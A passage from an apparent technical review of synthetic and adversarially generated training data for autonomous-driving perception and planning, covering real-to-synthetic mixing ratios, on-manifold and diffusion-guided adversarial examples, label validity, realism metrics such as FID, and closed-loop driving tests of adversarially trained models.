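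Xiao and colleagues attribute the success to two additions that bridge the domain gap: a line in the prompt that labels each scene as simulated or real, and a small network that encodes the position and lens geometry of each camera. Together they reduced the mixed-data model's overall error from 0.91 to 0.56 metres. But they also seem to help without simulated data, since the real-only model's error fell from 1.03 to 0.72 metres. Simulated data reduced the error by 0.12 metres without the additions and by 0.16 metres with them, so most of the improvement from the additions has little to do with the domain gap. A conventional planner, VAD, gained almost nothing from the hard cases. Its error on hard scenes fell from 0.88 to 0.87 metres.

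Simulated hard cases also include only the events someone thought to simulate. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) rates simulation and generative AI as poor at covering rare events, and real driving data as slightly better, because real recordings contain unplanned anomalies.

### How much synthetic data to add

Zhu and colleagues varied the synthetic share most systematically. They filmed village roads in Henan province, China, and built similar scenes in Unreal Engine. They trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images alone, with half as many synthetic images added, and with an equal number added. They measured mAP50 on 517 real test images.

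| Detector | Real only | Real to synthetic 1:0.5 | Real to synthetic 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 73.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| YOLOv8m | 71.4 | 73.6 | 69.9 |
| YOLOv5mu | 74.7 | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| YOLO26m | 70.7 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| RT-DETR-L | 73.6 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| Mean of all 13 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 66.9 |

Zhu and colleagues recommend the 1:0.5 mixture, which gave the highest single score. However, that mixture improved five of the 13 detectors, left one unchanged and made seven worse. At 1:1, twelve of the 13 scored below their real-only baselines, and the average score across all 13 fell by 3.1 points. Every detector trained for 100 epochs, so the 1:1 models processed about twice as much data as the real-only models. Extra training could therefore explain some of the gains at 1:0.5, but not the losses at 1:1.

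The test may slightly favour real data, because the test images appear to come from the same 145 minutes of video as the real training images. Rare objects stayed difficult. With the 1:0.5 mixture, YOLO11m scored 94.7 on cars but 56.0 on roadside stalls and 47.0 on railings. Zhu and colleagues give no scores by class for real-only training, so it is unclear whether the synthetic images helped with stalls and railings.

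*Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports a larger loss. Adding 4,000 synthetic samples to 4,000 real ones from the A2D2 driving dataset lowered 3D pedestrian detection from 34.4 to 27.5 mAP under the same training settings. The detector, SECOND, normally works on LiDAR points, where varied clothing textures matter little. The loss may therefore come from differences between the synthetic and real pedestrians in body shape or in the pattern of laser returns. Jadon and colleagues used the same detector for cars in KITTI, and joint training caused no loss.

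Two other studies did not find a point where gains reverse. *Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data* (2026) uses a generator to redraw footage from roadside cameras as a passing car would have seen it. Adding half as many generated frames as real ones raised mAP by 3.3 to 3.4 points for three detectors on real recordings from cars. *What Makes Synthetic Data Effective in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that mIoU on Cityscapes kept rising as synthetic images were added to a fixed real set. In *R&D* (2026), also a segmentation study, merging more synthetic images with the real ones made results worse, but pre-training on the synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones improved them. This improvement is what we would expect from the pedestrian example, since the final stage of training contains no misleading cue, but pre-training also raises the question of unequal epochs again.

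The choice of scenes can matter more than their number. In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 85,000 real scenes and a large pool of synthetic scenes reconstructed with Gaussian Splatting. Their method repeatedly trains a planner, finds the kinds of scene the planner handles badly, and selects similar scenes from the synthetic pool. The scores below are combined driving scores for the planner TransFuser, where higher is better.

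| Synthetic scenes added | Ordinary test (navtest) | Hard test (navhard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 24.4 |
| 237,000, unselected | 84.4 | 30.2 |
| 50,000, selected | 84.1 | 31.5 |
| 100,000, selected | 84.5 | 33.3 |

The selected sets are smaller than the unselected one, so longer training is unlikely to explain their advantage over it. Longer training could explain part of the gain over real data alone. The ordinary test contains 12,146 real scenarios. The hard test contains 244 real scenarios and 4,164 synthetic ones, which also come from Gaussian Splatting. Some of the gain on the hard test may therefore come from familiarity with such images rather than better driving in difficult real situations.

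Choosing which scenes to generate can also fit the training data to the test. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to edit training scenes so that they resemble those on which a detector does worst. The detector reaches 46.0 mAP on nuScenes, 4.1 points above a baseline trained with about twice as many synthetic frames. Models trained on real data alone and those trained on real and synthetic data all ran for 24 epochs, so the latter received more updates. In each round, the method targets the 75 validation scenes, out of 150, on which the detector scores lowest, and the final score comes from the same 150 scenes. No validation image enters the training set, but the choice of what to generate depends on the test scenes, so the gain on unfamiliar roads could be smaller.

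## Methods for keeping generated training data realistic, and tests of them

A search for scenes that make a detector fail will accept any scene with a high loss, including impossible and mislabelled ones. Suppose one scene contains a pedestrian in dark clothing who is hard to see, and the detector gives the right class a probability of 30%. In a second scene, the generator has left out the pedestrian but the label remains, and the probability is 1%. The cross-entropy losses are 1.2 and 4.6, so the search picks the second scene, and training on it teaches the detector to report people who are not there. Generated motion can also be unrealistic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) notes that CAT, a method that alters recorded traffic to cause collisions, can produce vehicles that spin in place.

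Engineers can restrict the search for adversarial examples, correct their labels, or discard unrealistic ones afterwards. Few groups have measured how these methods affect clean accuracy on road images, so much of the evidence comes from experiments on letters, digits and simulated robots.

### Searching a generator's latent space

A generative model turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. An attacker can change the code instead of the pixels and let the model draw the result. If the model draws only plausible images, the result is an on-manifold adversarial example. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained classifiers on such examples in three steps:

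1. For each class separately, train an encoder that turns an image into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image.
2. Encode a training image as z and find the change ζ to the code, with no element larger than η = 0.3, that most increases the classifier's loss on the decoded image.
3. Train the classifier on the decoded image with the original label, alongside an equal number of clean images.

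The objective is the usual min-max problem with the latent code in place of the pixels:

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{n} \max_{\lVert \zeta\rVert_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\text{dec}(z_n+\zeta);\, w),\, y_n\big)$$

Stutz and colleagues built one of their datasets, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A known program shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters, so the exact set of possible images is also known. On FONTS, on-manifold training clearly lowered the error on clean test images, especially when there were few training images, and the benefit remained when a learned decoder replaced the program. The gain was smaller on handwritten characters and almost disappeared on photographs of clothing and faces, which the decoders reproduced less faithfully. For the characters and clothing, Stutz and colleagues then replaced the decoder with adversarially chosen shifts, shears, scalings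 and rotations. This restored the gain and helped more than random transformations of the same kind.

Ordinary pixel-level adversarial training had the opposite effect on FONTS, needing about 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the clean accuracy of standard training. Stutz and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. A well-trained classifier has a loss near zero on all realistic images, so the loss hardly changes along the data manifold, the surface those images form. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so it must be almost perpendicular to the manifold, and a pixel attack that follows it produces unrealistic images. In support of this, they found that the realistic image closest to an attacked letter was nearly always the original letter. The network therefore has to learn noise patterns that never appear in the test set, as well as the letters.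 A latent attack can only tilt or stretch a letter, as happens in the test set, so the mistakes it finds are ones the network would also make on clean test data.

This supports Yi and colleagues' argument that training on changes that move images off the data manifold lowers clean accuracy. The size of the changes probably does not explain the difference, because pixel attacks usually altered the images less than latent attacks did.

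Like AdvProp, on-manifold training improved clean accuracy but left the classifiers about as vulnerable to the usual pixel attacks as before. Combining it with pixel-level training gave intermediate results, with better clean accuracy and less robustness than pixel-level training alone.

### When the label stops being true

The separate decoder for each class was essential. When Stutz and colleagues used one decoder for all classes, a change to the code could turn one letter into another while the label stayed the same. They reduced the maximum change to the code from 0.3 to 0.1, but some examples still changed class, and clean accuracy ended slightly below that of standard training. The images were just as realistic as before, so the drop is good evidence that wrong labels alone can cancel the benefit of realistic data.

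Stutz and colleagues therefore define a valid adversarial example as one whose original label is still the most probable label for the altered image. The attack in the two-class example of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this definition. With the numbers used earlier, a typical attacked input has one strong feature pointing to its original class and 100 weak features pointing to the other, which together make the other class about 3.5 million times more likely. Stutz and colleagues conclude that the example does not establish a trade-off for real data.

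Stutz and colleagues' definition works well for choosing training data but less well for describing an attacker. If someone alters a stop sign so that it statistically resembles a speed limit sign, it is still a stop sign and the car still has to stop. They accept that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

A driving generator takes a map of labels or a layout of boxes as input and generates an image to match. It cannot have one decoder per class, because a street scene contains many objects of several classes. The labels are only as accurate as the match between the generated image and the input.

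### Distance penalties and new labels

A budget stops the search at a fixed distance from the original scene. A penalty lets it go further where the model's performance falls quickly. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, used a penalty to retrain the vision and planning networks of simulated robots. Their search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -J(\bar v) + \kappa\,\lVert v-\bar v\rVert_2^2$$

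where v is the latent code of the original scene, v̄ is the altered code, and J is the cost of controlling the robot when it acts on what the networks output. The constant κ sets how strongly distance counts. If the cost rises at a steady rate g as the code moves away from v, the best distance is g/(2κ), so a tenfold increase in κ keeps the scene ten times closer to the original. Agarwal and Chinchali set κ to 30 for a robot moving around obstacles on a flat map, and to 100 for a robot arm and for an aircraft following a runway's centre line. On the flat map they compared values from 0.3 to 300 and confirmed that higher values produced easier scenes.

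They also decided for each task whether the old label still applied. Moving an obstacle changes the correct path, so for the flat map and the arm, a conventional planner that knew every obstacle's position computed a new path. The aircraft scenes kept their labels because fog and darkness don't change the runway's position.

The table gives the number of 2,200 flat-map test scenarios in which the robot hit an obstacle.

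| Training data | Ordinary scenarios | Larger, closer obstacles | Adversarial scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 original scenes | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
| With 10,000 more ordinary scenes | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
| With 10,000 randomly altered scenes | 321 | 489 | 933 |
| With 10,000 adversarial scenes | 334 | 422 | 623 |

In ordinary scenarios, the model trained with added adversarial scenes had 334 collisions, compared with 389 for the model without added scenes and 314 for the model trained with the same number of extra ordinary scenes. The last of these is the fairer baseline. Compared with it, the adversarially trained model collided in 20 more ordinary scenarios, or about 1% of them, but had 130 fewer collisions in the scenarios with larger, closer obstacles. No model was trained on adversarial scenes with uncorrected labels, so the contribution of the corrected labels is unknown.

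The penalty alone does not ensure that a label can still be inferred from the image. In some aircraft scenes, the search added a fog-like blur to the centre line. Slightly more blur might hide the line completely while barely changing the code, and the network would then have to give an exact position for an invisible line.

### Limits from physics, placement and print

Some limits can be set directly instead of learned from data. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) generate dangerous encounters with one other vehicle. Their search chooses that vehicle's acceleration and steering at each moment, and a simple model of vehicle motion turns these into a path, so the vehicle cannot slide sideways or spin on the spot. Further terms in the search keep it on the road, away from other traffic, and within realistic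 limits on steering and acceleration.

A separate solver then searches for a safe escape path for the car under test. If no path keeps the car at least 4 metres from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay, Seyam and colleagues treat the collision as unavoidable and reject the scene. They rejected 15% of attacks and used the escape path as the training label for the rest.

To test the labels, they trained the planner DiffusionDrive on the same scripted scenes with three different labels and measured how often it then crashed in simulated driving. The crash rate was 37.5% before this training and fell to 34.3% with paths from a learned model of human driving, 33.1% with a label that always said to brake, and 30.8% with the solved escape. The differences between the three are small, but they come from the labels alone. The perception network was frozen, so the experiment cannot show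 how such scenes affect a detector's clean accuracy.

For perception data, the corresponding limits are on an object's position, size and lighting. Cheng and colleagues eliminated about half of the increase in clean depth error by removing training images in which the pasted car overlapped other objects. Zeng and colleagues found that objects inserted far from the camera helped a detector more than close ones (40.5 mAP against 39.7), probably because close objects hid others that still had labels. They also got better results with 3D models built from objects in the driving dataset (40.7 mAP) than with models from a general-purpose generator whose style did not match (39.8 mAP).

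Printed attacks have a further limit, because a printer can reproduce only some colours. A common remedy adds a penalty to the attack's objective:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{patch}}\; \prod_{p\,\in\,P} |c-p|$$

Here c is a colour in the patch and P is the set of printable colours. If c equals any printable colour, one factor in the product is zero, so c adds nothing to the penalty. Limiting patches to printable colours probably matters more for protection on the road than for clean accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' depth experiments, training on two very different patterns gave clean errors within a centimetre of each other.

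### Diffusion models as a prior

Because a diffusion model removes noise in many small steps, an attacker can nudge the image after each one in the direction that raises a target network's loss, and the remaining steps pull it back towards plausible images. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, apply this to LiDAR scans stored as images in which each pixel holds a distance. Their generator draws a scan from a map of labels, such as road, car and building. After each denoising step, the attack changes the latent code z by

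$$z_{t-1} = z_{t-1}^{\text{denoised}} + s\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}$$

where g is the gradient of the segmentation loss and s is the strength of the guidance. The guidance begins halfway through the 50 steps, when the overall layout is already in place. Starting it earlier made the attack stronger and the scans less realistic.

The table compares guided scans with generated scans to which Bouras and colleagues added ordinary adversarial noise. It gives the relative drop in mIoU for the attacked network and for a second network that the attack did not use. FRID measures how much a set of scans differs statistically from real ones, and lower is better.

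| Attack | Loss of mIoU, attacked network | Loss of mIoU, second network | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guidance, s = 3 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Guidance, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guidance, s = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD noise, ε = 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD noise, ε = 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues point out that at similar FRID, guidance with s = 6 harms the second network more than faint noise does. They take this as a sign that guided scans exploit weaknesses that the two networks share. Another possibility is that the guidance distorted the cars until they were no longer recognisable, in which case both networks would correctly fail to find them. The second network's IoU for cars fell from 68.5 to 16.6 as the guidance rose to s = 10. Bouras and colleagues did not check whether the labels still fitted the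 scans, so the results cannot separate the two explanations.

Even without an attack, the two networks scored only 9.2 and 18.9 mIoU on generated scans, lower than on real ones. A different network trained on real scans reached 60.3 on the same dataset in tests by Jadon and colleagues. Nobody trained a network on the guided scans, but doing so could easily lower clean accuracy because the domain gap is so large.

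Starting from a real recording helps keep generated data realistic. MIRAGE, the attack in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), runs only 6 of the generator's 20 denoising steps, which preserves most of the original nuScenes scene. It limits changes to the scene's latent representation and searches within that limit for versions that make a map-building network detect nonexistent road boundaries or miss real ones. The same approach can guide traffic instead of images. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes SAFE-SIM, whose guidance encourages one vehicle to hit the tested car while keeping that vehicle on the road and the other vehicles apart.

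The computation required limits how far such scenes can replace pixel attacks in training. Adversarial training needs new attacks whenever the model changes, and *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation* describes diffusion as too slow for that. Seyam and colleagues used 1.4 GPU-hours to render one six-camera clip, and one attack would have needed about 60 renders. They instead ran the search on a fast approximation of the planner that works without images, and rendered only the 50 finished scenes. Both steps together took about 100 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 4,300 if the renderer had been part of the search. However, the resulting set is fixed, and detectors trained on fixed sets of patches or objects gained little protection against new ones.

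### Filtering the output

Another approach is to let the generator produce what it likes and throw away the failures. A discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, can do the sorting. With enough training data, its output approaches

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of the image among real and generated data. This rule rejects bad drawings, but it also rejects rare events. Suppose a lorry blocks a junction in one real image per million and in one generated image in ten. Even if the generated lorries are perfect, D is about 0.00001, and any sensible threshold removes them all. To avoid this, the discriminator could judge small crops, or compare each generated scene only with real scenes of the same kind, if there are any.

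A detector can check the labels by looking for each labelled object. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated scenes lack their labelled pedestrian, and the detector finds the pedestrian in 810 of the other 900. Keeping only the scenes where it finds the pedestrian removes all 100 bad scenes, but also the 90 good scenes that would be most useful for training it. If the scenes came from a search for ones that this same detector gets wrong, the filter would remove nearly all of them. A larger detector, too slow to run in a car, would be better for checking the labels.

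People can also review scenes, or an automatic score can stand in for them. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) use a score called PASS, which is 1 for identical images. It aligns an altered image with its original, so that a small shift or rotation doesn't lower the score, and then compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions. For an ImageNet experiment, they made 300,000 adversarial images and kept the roughly 250,000 that scored above 0.99. Because PASS needs an original to compare with, it suits edited recordings but not scenes generated from scratch. Human reviewers don't need an original and would easily notice a missing cyclist, but they may overlook faint textures that a network can use as a cue, so their time is probably better spent checking labels than appearance.

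### Translating images and aligning features

Image translation tries to close the domain gap after rendering. One network, G, redraws a rendered image in the style of real ones, and a discriminator judges the result. Since no real photograph matches the rendered scene exactly, the trainer often adds a second network, F, that translates back, and penalises any difference from the starting image:

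$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1$$

The penalty discourages G from removing objects, but the discriminator can still reward it for adding them. If real streets have more parked cars than simulated ones, adding cars makes the output look more real, but the added cars have no labels. Conditioning the translation on depth and object outlines reduces this risk. The best evidence for translation on driving data is Dream4Drive's comparison of redrawn objects with directly pasted ones, in which the resulting models differed by 1.4 mAP after long training.

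Feature alignment leaves the images alone and changes the network. A small classifier tries to tell from the backbone's features whether an image is synthetic, while the trainer updates the backbone to do its main task well and to make that classifier fail:

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\, L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda \min_{\phi} L_{\text{domain}}(\theta,\phi) \right]$$

Here θ and φ are the weights of the detector and the small classifier, and λ sets the strength of the alignment. In the earlier example of crisply outlined synthetic pedestrians, alignment would train the backbone to stop encoding the outline, which would restore the lost accuracy. This works because both sets contained pedestrians in the same proportion. Xiao and colleagues, however, deliberately gave their simulated data a far larger share of turns than the real data had, so features that describe turning help to identify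 synthetic images, and full alignment would suppress those features too.

### How to measure realism

Generator papers most often report the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pre-trained network turns every image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features in the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

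FRID is a version of FID for LiDAR. FID ignores labels, so it would stay the same if every bounding box in the generated set were wrong. It also rises when the generated set changes the mix of scenes, even if the change is useful. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature is 0 by day and 10 at night, and 10% of real images show night. A generated set of perfect images, half of them at night, has an FID of 20. A set with the real mix but a defect that shifts every value by 1 has an FID of 1, so the defective set scores better.

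*Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction, dividing the domain gap into appearance and composition, which includes the layout and the number, size and class of objects. It proposes metrics that estimate, without training a detector, how useful a synthetic set will be. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) adds that transfer to real images can depend strongly on lighting, occlusion, texture, object shape and unfamiliar background items. A single score is unlikely to capture all of these factors.

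A detector's score on generated copies of real scenes is more informative than FID in one way, because it falls when objects are missing or misplaced. Detectors reached 86% of their real-data score on InstaDrive's copies of nuScenes scenes and 68% on Dream4Drive's. On remote-sensing images from another generator, *FICGen* (2025) reports 82%. Training on a synthetic dataset can still do harm when the gap between real and synthetic scores is small. In the example with crisp outlines, a detector trained only on real crops, which lack those outlines, relies on shape and scores 84% on both real and synthetic crops, yet training on the synthetic crops lowers the score by six points. A large gap is also ambiguous, since scenes meant to be difficult should lower the score.

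### Whether realism scores predict accuracy

The most direct comparison of realism scores with training results comes from satellite and aerial images rather than driving. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) trained six segmentation networks on several datasets and averaged their F1 scores. Real training images alone had an FID of 2.1 against the test set and gave an F1 of 76.5. Adding generated images worsened the FID to 21.3 but raised F1 to 77.6. Human ratings were no better at predicting F1. A dataset that people rated 3.42 out of 5 for realism gave an F1 of 58.3, while one rated 3.09 gave 66.2. The generator with the worst FID and the worst human ratings still improved results when the researchers mixed its images with real ones.

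These comparisons show that ranking datasets by FID or by human opinion can put them in the wrong order. They don't prove that realism is irrelevant, because they cover only a few pairs of datasets, which differ in several ways. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, images from StyleGAN2 likewise had a better realism score than diffusion images but improved robust accuracy less.

The LiDAR scores of Bouras and colleagues show that such a measure may miss harmful changes. Adversarial noise at ε = 0.016 cut the attacked network's mIoU by 92% but raised FRID by less than one point. Gentle guidance produced a better FRID than that of the unattacked scans. A good FRID therefore cannot rule out other patterns that would mislead a network in training.

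There is less evidence on detector gaps for driving data. Dream4Drive had a larger gap than InstaDrive, and both produced useful training data, but their experiments differ too much to tell whether a smaller gap predicts a larger gain.

The remaining test is to train a model on synthetic images and test it on real ones, but which dataset does better depends on the task. On Cityscapes, a segmentation network trained on Synscapes scored 4.3 points higher than one trained on RealDriveSim. For object detection on Cityscapes, Jadon and colleagues found the reverse, with an AP50 of 44.1 for Synscapes and 48.6 for RealDriveSim.

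### Realism against difficulty

The most realistic adversarial images are not always the most useful. Rozsa and colleagues fine-tuned small digit classifiers on altered MNIST images and tested them on clean digits and 70,000 stored adversarial images.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Error on clean digits | Error on adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94% | 64.2% |
| One-step gradient-sign attack | 0.79% | 31.1% |
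| Smallest changes towards nine other classes | 0.68% | 21.1% |
| The same changes, enlarged by 5% | 0.67% | 14.9% |

Enlarging the changes made the images less like the originals, but removed almost a third of the remaining adversarial errors and left clean error about the same. When Rozsa and colleagues grouped the images by PASS similarity score, those with intermediate scores produced better classifiers than the most or least similar ones. Images that hardly differ from the originals add little to training, and heavily distorted ones are poor examples of their class. The results overstate robustness because the test images came from attacks on the original classifiers, not the fine-tuned ones. Still, keeping only the images with the highest PASS scores would have discarded the best training images.

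A generator also cannot produce kinds of scenes that are missing from its training data. In the aircraft task of Agarwal and Chinchali, the vision network had trained only on afternoon images, and adversarial scenes lowered its control cost at night by 36% compared with random image changes. Agarwal and Chinchali acknowledge that the search could reach night scenes because the generator had trained on night images. A generator trained only on afternoon images would have passed any test of realism against afternoon data but would not have helped at night. For driving, this suggests broadening the generator's training data before refining the search. The extra recordings need far less labelling than a detector's training data.

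Separating content from appearance makes it easier to generate rare events that still look realistic. Seyam and colleagues trained their renderer only on nuScenes, where dangerous encounters are rare. But a search chose how the attacking vehicle moved, within physical limits, so it could find manoeuvres that the dataset lacked, and the renderer only had to draw familiar cars in unusual positions. In the finished videos, the original SparseDrive planner hit the attacker in 32 of 50 scenes and the original DiffusionDrive planner in 26 of 50, so many of the failures found in the simplified scenes also occurred with camera images. This separation would not help with an overturned lorry or a horse on the carriageway if the renderer had never seen one. Those examples still have to come from real recordings or from 3D models that someone has built.

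## Driving tests and evidence from whole systems

Accuracy on individual images is a poor guide to how well a car will drive. Suppose a detector finds pedestrians in 90% of camera frames after standard training and in 88% after adversarial training. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the drop hardly matters, because at 12 frames a second the chance of missing the same pedestrian for a whole second is still less than one in a billion. But the same drop could come from one pedestrian in fifty whom the detector now misses in every frame, and the car might hit that person.

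Steering errors of the same average size can also have different effects. At 20 metres per second, a steady heading error of half a degree moves a car sideways by about 17 centimetres every second, whereas errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out. Once a car has drifted, its camera also records the road from an angle that is rare in the training data, because human drivers mostly stay in the middle of the lane. The model's errors thus cause a distribution shift, which may make its next prediction worse.

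An open-loop test compares a model's outputs with a recorded drive. It cannot detect this drift, because the recorded car stays on course whatever the model predicts. In a closed-loop test, the outputs steer the vehicle, usually in a simulator. Closed-loop tests better reflect driving on the road, but they make the cause of a failure harder to identify, since a crash can result from an error in perception, in predicting what other vehicles will do, or in planning.

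### Where a robot's errors fell

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) studied a small wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognizes hand gestures in camera images so that the person can turn following on and off. Another maps a 2D LiDAR scan to one of seven movements.

They trained the gesture network with FGSM at budgets of 1 and 2. For the LiDAR network they used a generalisation of adversarial training, which they call safety-domain training. The trainer specifies whole sets of inputs, D₁ to Dₖ, with an acceptable answer z for each, and minimises

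$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde{x}\in D_j} L(z_j, f_\theta(\tilde{x}))$$

Here the sets contained scans with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres in front of the robot, and any output except a forward movement was acceptable. The trainer computed an upper bound on the worst loss in each set instead of searching for an attack, so the finished network came with a guarantee. Level 1 covered obstacles that blocked three neighbouring laser rays, level 2 covered a single blocked ray, and level 3 also allowed longer distances on the other rays.

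Each network then went through seven scenarios on the real robot.

| Network | Training | Clean validation accuracy | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Standard | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Adversarial, ε = 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Adversarial, ε = 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| LiDAR | Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios passed |
| LiDAR | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 passed |
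| LiDAR | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 passed |
| LiDAR | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | none passed |

The gesture network lost 5.6 points at a budget of 1 with no visible increase in errors, although two errors are too few to rule out a moderate one. The count also leaves out harmless mistakes, such as reading "enable" when the robot is already following. At a budget of 2, errors rose ninefold and occurred in every scenario.

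A loss of 7.9 points did more damage in the LiDAR network. At level 1 the robot could no longer get around a set of boxes or along a narrow hallway. The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those where they were trained not to. A robot in a hallway is often in such situations, so the errors occurred where they did the most harm. The network with standard training passed every scenario, but an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

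Lechner and colleagues distinguish transient errors, which are scattered, from conditional errors, which are concentrated in one kind of situation. They prove that the expected loss is no higher inside the protected sets than outside them. The proof assumes that the loss on ordinary data stays above the level that training enforces inside the sets, which comes close to assuming the result, so the robot runs are better evidence.

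### Crashes in simulated driving

In 2022, Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer methods had solved the problem. They trained 456 models on three tasks: driving, gesture recognition and LiDAR following. In the driving task, a network predicts the curvature of the road ahead from a camera image, and its prediction steers a car in VISTA, a simulator built on recorded drives.

The baseline was a convolutional network with 440,000 parameters. The alternatives were a larger network with 7.7 million parameters, a vision transformer with 2 million, and versions of the baseline with smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay or adversarial weight perturbation. Adversarial weight perturbation also disturbs the network's weights during training, in the direction that raises the loss, so that the trained network depends less on their exact values. The researchers trained each model at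 every budget from 0 to 8, using a version of FGSM that takes several smaller steps.

For each model and budget, the study ran 400 simulations, 100 each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions, and counted how often the car left the road. The training data came only from summer and winter, in separate recordings. Most models with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. Adversarial training increased the number of crashes, and at the larger budgets no model drove safely. The larger network and the transformer performed best under heavy adversarial training, which is consistent with the theorem on model size. Stronger weight decay helped only at small budgets, and the smoother activation functions made driving worse.

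Adversarial training was especially harmful in conditions missing from the training data, above all in autumn. This is evidence against the idea that ignoring faint pixel patterns helps a network cope with a new season by making it rely more on the shape of the road. The results also suggest that tests in familiar conditions can understate the loss of clean accuracy.

The crash counts measure how much adversarial training worsens ordinary driving, but not how much it helps under attack. They come from small networks that use images of 160 by 48 pixels, less than 1% of the pixels in a nuScenes camera image. A distant bend covers very few pixels at that size, so the network may have had few robust cues to use. The study also tested most of the improvements separately on the driving task. The combination that did best on gestures, a large pre-trained transformer with weight perturbation, was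 never used to drive a car.

### A counterexample from gesture recognition

For the gesture task, Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on about 1,800 images. They measured clean accuracy on 459 new images resembling real use of the robot, and robust accuracy on the original validation set at a budget of 8.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
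| ResNet-50, standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 87.2% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-152, ε = 4 with weight perturbation | 67.3% | 78.0% |
| ViT-Small, standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large, standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, ε = 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large, ε = 8 with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The last row is the best evidence in either study that robustness need not lower clean accuracy. ViT-Large, a transformer with 304 million parameters, had clean accuracy 3 points higher than the same architecture with standard training. Its robust accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy only because the two were measured on different images, and the newly collected images used for clean accuracy were probably harder.

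The gain is uncertain, because clean accuracy varied by about 3 points between training runs. ViT-Large also did poorly with standard training, scoring 8 points lower than the much smaller ViT-Small. It may have overfitted the small dataset, in which case adversarial training helped partly by preventing that. The robust ViT-Large scored 5.2 points lower than the best standard network, which is the relevant comparison for a developer free to choose any network. A stronger attack might also lower the robust score.

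Increasing network size alone did little to improve accuracy. After adversarial training, several of the larger ResNets fell to about 41.7% accuracy on the new images and 44% on the validation images. "Idle" gestures made up 41.4% and 44.6% of those sets, so these networks probably gave the same answer to almost every image, as the small networks of Mądry and colleagues had done. In the LiDAR task, a network 16 times as large raised accuracy at safety level 2 only from 76.3% to 78.5%.

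### Adversarial training of a whole driving system

End-to-end driving systems join perception, prediction and planning in one trainable model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, applied adversarial training to two of these, UniAD and VAD. For UniAD, the method works as follows:

1. Start from a model that has already had standard training.
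2. Add noise to the camera images and to the signals that pass between the tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning modules. Five steps of PGD choose the noise that most increases the sum of all the modules' losses.
3. Update the model on the altered data, for three passes over the dataset.
4. Every 100 batches, adjust how much each module's loss counts, according to how quickly it has been changing.

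Using the summed loss worked better than giving each module's noise its own target. Det-AdvProp had found the opposite for an object detector's two losses, but it compared clean accuracy. Noise between tracking and motion prediction contributed most to robustness, so how perception errors pass to the next module seems to matter a lot.

The open-loop test on nuScenes measures the average distance, over the next three seconds, between the planned path and the human driver's path.

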